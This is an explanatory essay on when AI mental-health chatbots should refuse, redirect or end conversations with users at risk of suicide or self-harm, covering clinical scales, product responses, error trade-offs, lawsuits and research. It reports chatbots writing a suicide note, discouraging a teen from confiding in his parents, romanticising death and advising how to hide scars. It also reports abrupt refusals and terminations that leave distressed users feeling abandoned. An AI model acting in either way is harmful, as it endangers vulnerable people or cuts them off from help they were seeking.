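# Safe or safe enough: when AI mental-health applications should refuse, redirect or end a conversation

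## What an application can do when a user shows signs of risk

Millions of people use AI chatbots to talk about emotional distress, and some of them write about suicide or self-harm. Many have nobody else to talk to about it. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A chatbot costs little or nothing and is available at any hour.

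When a user writes something that suggests danger, the software must reply within seconds, usually without knowing the person's history and with no human watching. Companies therefore decide in advance which signs count and whether the chatbot should keep talking, point the user to human help, decline a request or end the conversation. Clinicians, companies and regulators disagree about where to set these thresholds. Software that stops at every sign of danger may abandon people whose risk is remote, but continuing to talk may fail someone who is about to act.

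### Three kinds of product

Most people who confide in software use a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The makers built these for any task, so a message about suicide may come from a person in crisis, or from a novelist, a nurse or a student writing an essay. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health until 2015, cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

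Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character over many conversations. A crisis message conflicts with this design because it breaks character. Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, describes a May 2024 podcast interview in which Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi.ai, was asked what would happen if a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. He said the companion would keep speaking as itself, without "corporate-speak", and would work out what helped the user best. Casey Newton, one of the interviewers, called it "kind of absurd" to prioritize staying in character.

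Purpose-built applications are chatbots designed and trained for mental-health support. Examples include Therabot and Slingshot's Ash, which runs a separate safety classifier alongside the model that writes the replies. Their developers can assume that distress is the normal subject of conversation. If such an application avoided every mention of despair, it would avoid much of what its users came to discuss.

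### From passive ideation to intent

Clinicians do not treat suicidal thinking as something a person either has or lacks. The tool that Saltz and Leibowicz single out as a common language among providers is the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, an intention or a plan;
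3. thoughts that include a possible method, without any intention to act;
4. thoughts with some intention to act, but without a worked-out plan;
5. thoughts with a specific plan and the intention to carry it out.

The first of the scale's five levels is passive ideation, and the other four are active ideation. The scale records behaviour, such as preparations and past attempts, separately. Remote risk means distress or suicidal thinking without evidence that the person is about to act, while imminent danger means signs that the person intends to act soon. Somebody at the first or second level is usually at remote risk, but the levels do not match this distinction exactly, because they grade how far the thinking has gone, and a person with a plan may intend to act months later.

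Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people also move between levels of risk in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. An assessment made at the tenth message can therefore be wrong by the fortieth. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Clinicians call this non-suicidal self-injury and treat it differently from suicidal thoughts. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the better-tested treatments for both problems, teaches people who self-injure other ways to cope with distress while acknowledging the purpose the injury serves. For suicidal thoughts, a clinician may use a safety plan, a document that clinician and patient write together, listing warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. Even so, earlier self-injury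 is among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk.

Software tends to group suicide and self-harm together. Saltz and Leibowicz did the same in their primer, partly because AI systems in spring 2026 had trouble identifying a writer's precise intent, and Anthropic uses a single classifier for both. Someone who self-injures with no thought of dying is therefore likely to see the same suicide helpline as someone with a suicide plan.

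### The range of responses

Companies can choose from at least seven responses, listed here roughly in order of how far each departs from an ordinary reply. A product can combine several of them.

The mildest response is to continue the conversation, acknowledge what the person has written, and ask whether they are thinking of suicide, whether they have a plan, and whether they are safe now. Developers build this behavior into the model itself. In December 2025 Anthropic described two ways to do so: a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and reinforcement learning, meaning training that rewards appropriate replies. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI asked clinicians to write ideal responses and to rate the model's own. Crisis lines use a comparable routine, known as Question,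 Persuade, Refer, which members of the public can learn. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether a chatbot might do the same, asking the questions and directing people to care without pretending to be an emergency service.

A crisis referral directs the user to a crisis line, an emergency service, a clinician or a trusted person. The model can write it into the reply, or the product can attach the local number automatically. Small differences in the user's wording can change the referral. When Hepburn told ChatGPT only that she was in crisis, it recommended a hotline or text line. When the message also contained the word "suicidal", the reply was more direct and asked her to contact a professional, a helpline or someone she trusted. A referral can accompany an offer to keep talking or replace it. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical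 Center, described the usual reply to Hepburn as the second kind: "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else."

An application can refuse a request openly or by changing the subject. Developers train the model to recognise and refuse certain requests. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show local crisis resources, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The model can also decline only the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with caution, which OpenAI calls safe completion.

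Whether a request is unsafe may depend on what the user wrote in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the then default model's safe-response performance rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Google has taken a blunter approach with Gemini. In Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 survey of company policies, when Gemini's filters flagged a prompt as probably about self-harm or suicide, the user received crisis resources and the model did not continue the conversation.

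A banner interrupts less than a refusal does, but it involves a second system, a risk classifier, which is separate from the model that writes the replies and labels messages by the danger they suggest. Anthropic explains that the classifier on Claude.ai is a small AI model that scans active conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or resources for the user's country. These come from a directory that the crisis-support company ThroughLine maintains for more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, which is acceptable because a novelist can ignore the banner and go on writing.

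The company can also pass the conversation to another model. When a classifier detects distress, a router (software that picks which model answers) switches models within the same chat. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI said it did this because such models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

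### Alerting a person

All the responses described so far leave it to the user to contact another person. In escalation, the system brings someone in, whether a clinician on staff, a crisis worker or somebody the user has chosen. OpenAI has built two forms of escalation.

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's. Software detects messages that suggest serious self-harm concerns, a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, and the parent then gets an email, a text message or a push notification. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, parents cannot read the conversations, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company extended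 the alerts to eating disorders in August 2026 and began automatically placing users in the teen version when they give an age from 13 to 17 or when its software estimates that they are under 18.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, the version for adults, in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that indicates a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. Human reviewers then read the case, and OpenAI says it tries to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

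Trusted Contact works only if the user has set it up beforehand. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account in September and found no mention of the feature. When she asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers.

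The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reported failures in the parental alerts. Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children, ran more than 4,000 prompts for the assessment before and after the August launch. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, they wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent account. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, and the institute inferred that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI disputes this, and told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

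The published results fit either explanation, because an account with weeks of history has presumably also been linked for weeks. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who has just linked the accounts has no protection for part of a day, quite possibly the same day something made them worry.

Neither form of alert goes to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred such cases to law enforcement or connected users in danger directly to human support.

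### Ending the conversation

Conversation termination, which ends or locks a chat so that the user cannot continue it, is the most drastic response. The best-documented version comes from Anthropic, which in August 2025 gave two of its models a way to close a chat in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. The main motive was the possibility that the models have interests worth protecting, about which the company says it is highly uncertain. The feature was not designed for people at risk. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. The user can then send no more messages in that chat, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to branch off from it.

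Anthropic instructs Claude not to use its ability to end conversations when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This instruction doesn't clearly cover an abusive user who writes of wishing to be dead but shows no sign of acting on it.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for all users under 18 by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered the limit. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company had faced several legal complaints about its treatment of minors, including a parent's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

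Character.AI based this cut-off on age, so a teenager who had never mentioned distress lost the companion along with one who mentioned it every night. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, feared the loss could push some minors towards self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teen safety, announced the change widely and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, Dupré (2026) reported in October in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories.

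A conversation can also end for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a message limit. While testing chatbots in 2025, Hepburn told Claude that she was in crisis, was suicidal and needed help right away. Although she had a paid membership, she received a notice that she had reached her message limit until one o'clock and that an older model might still be available. This was one test of one product, and Anthropic has since added its crisis banner, but its December 2025 account of the safeguards does not mention users who have run out of messages. Hepburn argues that a chatbot should at least respond to an emergency after a user reaches the limit.

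### How often it happens, and two ways to be wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

Insel put ChatGPT's audience at roughly 800 million people a week, which makes the first figure about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and by September the company was claiming over a billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the share has stayed the same, the first figure is now at least 1.5 million people a week, but whether it has is unknown. NPR was still using the 2025 data in September 2026 when it wrote of "more than a million" weekly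 users.

The percentage covers less than press reports often suggest. It counts explicit signs of planning or intent, roughly the top of the Columbia scale, so it excludes a user who writes only of wishing not to wake up. It also depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

The rarity of dangerous conversations also affects the errors a system makes. It can fail to recognise a person at risk (a false negative) or give a crisis response to someone who is not in the danger it infers (a false positive). OpenAI says in a footnote to its estimate that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

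Missing fewer at-risk users can mean raising many more false alarms, as some invented but plausible numbers show. Suppose an application has a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. A classifier that recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 1,425 people, miss 75 and raise 9,985 false alarms, so seven of every eight flags are wrong. If the developers make the classifier more sensitive, so that it recognises 99% of those at risk and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will miss only 15 people but raise nearly 50,000 false alarms.

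The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. A needless banner briefly irritates the user, but a needless message to a parent reveals something a teenager may have wanted to keep private, and a needless termination shuts a person out. A company can therefore sensibly use a low threshold for one response and a high one for another. OpenAI has human reviewers check what its classifier flags before an alert is sent. Even so, HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reported that the company expected occasional false alarms and preferred them to staying silent. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that its systems had missed some content that should have been blocked, usually because a classifier rated it as less severe than it was.

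Companies now publish some figures on how often their models mishandle signs of risk and how often they refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on related subjects. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 78% of the time. A person in distress is more likely to have a longer conversation than to send a single message.

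Outside tests can produce less favorable results. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that, after the launch of its teen version, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers judged warranted, across several mental health conditions. OpenAI responded, in Fried's report, that it was showing hotline resources to under-18 users more often. That is weak evidence that ChatGPT misses fewer warranted referrals, because false alarms raise the number of hotline displays as much as correct referrals do.

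Both sides also need someone to judge which referrals were warranted, and experts disagree on this. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Platformer, reporting on the same exercise, found little agreement on what developers should do when a user discloses thoughts of self-harm.

People disagree about thresholds partly because they disagree about which of these errors counts. People who want an application to be "safe" generally aim for no missed cases and accept a great many false alarms in return. People who ask whether it is "safe enough" weigh both errors, because they think a false alarm can also do damage. Saltz and Leibowicz give them some support when they write that cutting off a conversation, and so abandoning a user in crisis, may itself be a harm. In the invented example, the more sensitive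 classifier recognises 60 more people at risk and raises about 40,000 more false alarms. Someone who counts only missed cases will accept that trade, but someone who counts both errors will first want to know whether a false alarm brings up a banner or locks the chat.

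## The case for stopping early and handing over to people

Some people want a chatbot to hand a distressed user over to a person as soon as it notices the distress. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) makes this case for teenagers. The group's researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They rated the risk "unacceptable" and concluded that teenagers should not use any of the four for emotional support. For those who do anyway, they want "rapid handoff to appropriate human care, not extended engagement with AI". They say a chatbot that detects a mental health concern should give crisis resources, urge the teenager to contact a trusted adult at once, "end the conversation or redirect firmly to human support", and ask no follow-up questions that invite a reply. This threshold is very low, because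 the concerns they tested include anxiety and attention problems as well as suicidal thoughts.

Ziv Ben-Zion, a neuroscientist who studies stress and trauma, proposed a milder interruption at a higher threshold in *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025), a comment in *Nature*. He suggested that chatbots pause when they detect severe distress. His concern comes from laboratory work in which people reacted physically to computer-generated faces showing sadness or fear, even though they knew the faces were artificial. That finding helps explain why a chatbot's sympathy can affect people so strongly, but it is not evidence about how a pause would affect them.

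The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which covers users of all ages, tells the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, though it accepts them as a supplement to professional care. It asks developers to "detect and interrupt harmful conversations", such as those involving self-harm, and to build tested routes to human help for users in crisis, but it does not ask them to end the conversation. It also acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet some young people have, and lists the proper role of AI in crisis care among the questions researchers still have to answer.

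### How the argument runs

One reason to hand over early is that a clinician can observe a patient's face, posture and tone of voice and usually knows some of the patient's history, while most chatbots work from text or speech alone. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, said she would begin with a suicidal client by asking what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it.

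A chatbot can ask those questions too, but it cannot visit the person or make sure that they reach care. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that somebody who intends to die needs a human who is trained in risk assessment and can get them into care. Companies could partly remove this limitation, and the alerts that OpenAI now sends to parents and trusted contacts are a first, incomplete attempt.

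Irreversibility gives the argument much of its force. A user can recover from an unnecessary interruption, but nobody can undo a death. The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a user is in danger, D the harm that stopping would prevent if they are, and C the harm that stopping would do if they are not. Stopping is then the better choice when

pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D).

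If D is a thousand times as large as C, the threshold is about 0.1%, and even a faint sign of danger justifies stopping.

Taken literally, this argument would require the chatbot to stop talking to everyone, because OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% puts even a user chosen at random above the threshold. The error is to treat D as the harm of a death, when it is only the harm that stopping prevents. If stopping rarely prevents a death, D is small, however terrible each death is. If being cut off makes things worse for some people in danger, D could even be negative, and a death that follows an interruption is as irreversible as any other. Irreversibility is a good reason to accept many false alarms for a response that works, but it isn't evidence that any particular response does.

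People often begin with a minor problem and reach something serious many messages later, when a chatbot may be worse at noticing it. In autumn 2025, Common Sense Media tested four chatbots on 13 mental health conditions, using both single messages and long conversations. All four usually responded well to a single message that explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but in long conversations they missed signs that testers had spread over several messages. When a tester told ChatGPT outright about hurting herself, it expressed concern, gave two crisis lines and urged her to tell an adult. In a longer conversation with less explicit hints, it recommended products for hiding the scars.

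A companion chatbot can deteriorate in the same way. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) tested five "therapist" characters on Character.AI. Two of them at first discouraged a user from abruptly stopping antidepressants, but later drew up plans for coming off them. If a chatbot's judgement worsens during a conversation, it makes sense to hand the user over to a person while the chatbot can still detect the problem.

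The case for stopping early is stronger for some models than for others. Common Sense Media found that Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered warning signs, and that it grew more insistent as the signs accumulated. When a tester played down a series of impulsive decisions, Claude returned to the subject and kept urging the tester to speak to a school counsellor or another adult. The researchers still judged Claude unsafe for teenagers, but a rule that ended the chat at the first concern would have prevented the persistence they praised.

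Remembering earlier warning signs would also help with gradual decline, but recommendations on memory conflict. The American Psychological Association wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users do not come to feel they are in a continuous relationship with it, whereas OpenAI's safety summaries cannot work without some memory of earlier conversations.

Critics also distrust the companies' motives. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model of general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, researchers at the nonprofit Data & Society, argue in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* that a company that measures attention has little reason to reward a reply that interrupts the user's engagement. Such a company might keep a user talking after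 a disinterested counsellor would have brought in somebody else.

This is a good reason not to let the companies set the threshold on their own, but it is weaker evidence that any particular reply is harmful. Common Sense Media's examples of engagement-seeking include a chatbot that gave crisis resources and then offered to stay with the user while they worked out whom to contact. A good friend might make the same offer. Companies also have a motive to stop too soon, because ending a chat at the first mention of suicide leaves less text that could be used against them in a lawsuit.

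### Three deaths

Supporters of stopping early often cite deaths that followed long exchanges with a chatbot. Three of the better-documented cases involve ChatGPT, but as of early December 2026, no court had ruled on its role in any of them.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who had moved in with her parents, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later a friend found her conversations with ChatGPT, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of them with NPR. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage, suggested a therapist and a safety plan, and gave her the number for the US crisis line, 988. Nobody knows whether she called. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one when she asked a third time.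 According to Reiley, it never assessed how likely her daughter was to act. Rottenberg's human therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, and that she and her husband chose not to sue. But Reiley thinks that without ChatGPT her daughter would have told the people around her more and might still be alive.

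Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to an encyclopedia article on the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and talked him out of telling them. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were, and that the company did not end them because it put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). The suit claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

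OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says in its answer that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it.

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raines' suit. By December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield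 the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026.

One of the newer suits in the coordinated group concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced the filing that October. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), his father, Charbel Habib, says that exchanges with ChatGPT about ancient philosophy led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that in late March Mathias wrote to ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. According to The San Francisco Focal's summary of their account, ChatGPT romanticised death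 and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family also alleges that on April 22 it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. It is not clear from the summary whether ChatGPT also gave him a crisis referral.

### Whether stopping would have changed the outcome

Ending the chat might have led Rottenberg to confide in her parents or her therapist, or it might have left her with the same secret and nobody to tell. Reiley's regret is about months of reliance on the chatbot, so it counts more against letting ChatGPT act as a therapist at all than against letting it continue after a particular message.

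Whiteside read the log and found different faults. She told NPR that ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. It did not recognise her shame, explore why she would not tell her therapist, or help her find a way to tell them. Correcting those failures would have meant talking more about her suicidal thoughts. But ChatGPT should have refused the third request for a suicide note, as it had the first two, although nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

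The Raine case offers more support for stopping, if the parents' allegations are true. They say OpenAI had already detected the danger but failed to respond adequately. OpenAI says the chatbot referred him to help more than 100 times, but this does not fully answer the allegation because it does not cover what the chatbot wrote in between. A suggestion to seek help is much less useful if the same chatbot is also discouraging a boy from telling his parents. Ending the conversation would have stopped such replies, at least until he opened another one. Training the model never to write them would have prevented them in both that conversation and the next.

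About four weeks passed between Habib's first suicidal messages and the exchange about the posts. His father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had felt he was "totally safe". If the alleged dates are right, a warning in late March would have given them weeks to act, whereas closing the chat would not have alerted them. OpenAI already offered parental alerts by then, but only for linked accounts.

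The three cases therefore share secrecy and a lack of escalation more clearly than they share a chatbot that kept talking. In each, the conversations contained information that the family did not have. But we cannot tell from three deaths how often continuing does harm. Journalists and lawyers learn of these conversations because someone died, and a person who talked to a chatbot through a bad night and survived has no reason to file a complaint.

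### Refusing, referring and ending

People who call for chatbots to stop early often demand that the software refuse to give harmful information, refer the user to people, and end the conversation. Their argument supports some of these demands more strongly than others.

The case for refusal is strong because harmful information or encouragement can contribute to an irreversible act, while most other users lose little without it. A novelist may lose a detail but can keep working on the chapter. The chatbot can also refuse the same things to everyone, so it has less need to work out who is in danger. It can do this without ending the conversation, but it has to keep refusing when the user asks again, and it must not encourage suicide or discourage someone from confiding in others.

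A chatbot's limits are a reason to refer users to people, but they are also why a phone number is not enough. A chatbot that cannot follow up cannot check whether the user called. Rottenberg received a referral, and by OpenAI's count Raine received more than a hundred. Common Sense Media itself observes that giving a referral is different from helping someone reach care.

The argument supports escalation to a person. Wilcox told NPR that she would like a trained person, perhaps from 988, to join the conversation. She called Trusted Contact a small step in the right direction. It leaves the responsibility with the user, who can switch to an account without a contact, and a contact who declines the invitation may add to the user's distress. In Undark, Singh and Garofalo ask for live connections to crisis lines, clinics and licensed professionals. They also want records of what the system detected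 and tried, so that outside reviewers can find failures.

Ending the conversation is harder to justify, because it must also be true that people who lose the chatbot will turn to a person and that those who keep it will fare worse. Common Sense Media tested neither claim. It did not follow users over time, and it states that it did not evaluate whether the crisis lines help or whether teenagers act on the advice to seek care.

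The argument supports ending a chat in two narrower circumstances. One is when the chatbot has begun to do harm, as in a test where Gemini told a teenager with apparent delusions that her ability to see the future was remarkable. A model doing this is unlikely to detect the problem, so a separate classifier or a human reviewer would have to intervene. The other is when a person has taken over. Ben-Zion's pause could help if it held the chat open for the few minutes a counsellor needed to join. If no counsellor is coming, a pause leaves the user with a phone number, which is what ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg.

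## The case for staying in the conversation

When a patient mentions suicide, a therapist usually asks about it instead of ending the session, and what she does next depends on the answers. People who want chatbots to stay in the conversation take this practice as their model. A single sentence about wanting to disappear reveals little about how much danger the writer is in, and an application that stops there cannot find out more. They also argue that the interruption can hurt someone who has just disclosed something painful.

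### Why clinicians ask

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of how people experience chatbot refusals, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed a mental health professional who described the usual routine for assessing suicide risk. She asks whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out, has the means and has tried before. Every yes raises her concern. She may also ask the person to rate their intent from one (no intention to act) to five (an attempt is under way). A higher number calls for a stronger intervention.

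Clinicians grade the danger in this way because suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts. *Depression in patients with spondyloarthritis*, a clinical review, cites a British survey from 2000 in which nearly one in six people had wished to be dead or considered suicide, and 4.4% had attempted it. On those figures, roughly three in four people who had such thoughts had never attempted suicide. The review lists a plan, a past attempt, a recent onset and the time spent thinking about suicide as signs of higher risk. A chatbot can learn these details only by asking, unless the user volunteers them.

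Many people do not volunteer suicidal thoughts. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes software that estimates from people's written answers how much support they need. Its estimates improved significantly when the researchers added an explicit question about suicide. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the psychotherapists who supplied the benchmark had assessed suicidality just before they judged each person's need. Still, a risk classifier that only scans what users write will miss risks they don't mention.

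People have long worried that asking about suicide might plant the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members feared that suicide research could increase participants' risk. Some of the cancer-care staff interviewed for *Practitioners' perspective* had the same fear about their patients.

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether asking people about suicide harms them, and have not found that it does. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined results from 13 articles and found no significant ill effect. *What's the harm in asking?* reviewed 17 studies and pooled the eight that compared people who had been asked with people who had not, and it also found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* covered 18 studies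 and found small improvements, with suicidal thoughts falling by 0.13 of a standard deviation and the odds of suicidal behaviour about 29% lower. The fall in suicidal thoughts was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults, although this was a before-and-after comparison, and some people would have felt better anyway.

A chatbot might ask the same user about suicidal thoughts many times, so the effect of repetition matters too. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed patients who answered frequent questions for four weeks. Their suicidal thoughts did not get worse as the questions accumulated, though a few patients reacted badly to being asked.

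None of this shows that asking prevents suicide. Smith (2023), in *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?*, summarises a systematic review that found suicide screening reduced neither suicidal thoughts nor attempts and may have increased attempts, though the evidence was very limited. The studies of asking about suicide took place in research and clinical settings, where somebody has usually planned how to respond to a worrying answer. They remove one reason for a chatbot to avoid the question, but they do not show that a long conversation afterwards is safe.

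### The harm of an abrupt refusal

Some researchers think that cutting off a distressed user can itself cause harm. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", which they define as psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons, especially without any transition. The harm is "secondary" because the protective measure causes it, much as a medical treatment can have side effects.

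They propose that the harm develops in stages. A user confides in a chatbot, receives warm replies and comes to trust it, sometimes with a feeling close to attachment. Then a message triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot sends a scripted disclaimer or closes the chat, often just when the user has disclosed the most. The user cannot see the rule and takes the change as a personal rejection. The user may then feel ashamed, confused or abandoned, and may stop seeking help from people as well as from software.

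In psychotherapy, by comparison, ending treatment suddenly and without a transition counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. Ni and Yang argue that a therapist who acts firmly to keep a patient safe is not abandoning them, because she explains what she is doing and maintains the relationship throughout.

The concept is plausible but untested. Ni and Yang illustrate it with one anonymous post from the social network RedNote, whose author felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted the exchange. They call their account a heuristic and ask for long-term studies that separate the harm done by a refusal from the distress the person already felt. One of the two authors founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health.

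Earlier interviews make the sense of rejection, at least, hard to dismiss. In early 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024). Most used Inflection's chatbot Pi, and most reported benefits. A majority also said that safety messages had disrupted the sense of sanctuary they valued. An 18-year-old in Britain said that when the chatbot rejects a show of emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A 24-year-old Czech woman told the chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and that it had not helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional.

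These were the closest any of the 19 participants came to describing harm from a chatbot. But they had volunteered, mostly had milder conditions, and were using models that companies have since replaced. The study is evidence that refusals can hurt people, but weaker evidence that today's refusals often do.

After a chatbot flagged one of his messages, a 25-year-old American began to avoid whatever he thought had triggered the flag, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". If many users react as he did, a low threshold for flagging messages will make a classifier less able to detect people at risk, because they will learn to leave out the words that trigger it. Human escalation can have the same effect. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when she has to report their suicidal intent, and some vow never to tell her anything again. She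 hopes to repair the relationship afterwards, but she thought a chatbot might not be able to.

A company may not notice when ending a conversation fails the user. The Hemingway Report, a newsletter about the mental health industry, invents a user called Sarah who tells ChatGPT that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. The conversation stops and a crisis number appears. She closes the app without calling, but the company records a successful response to self-harm risk.

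### How users and professionals judge refusals

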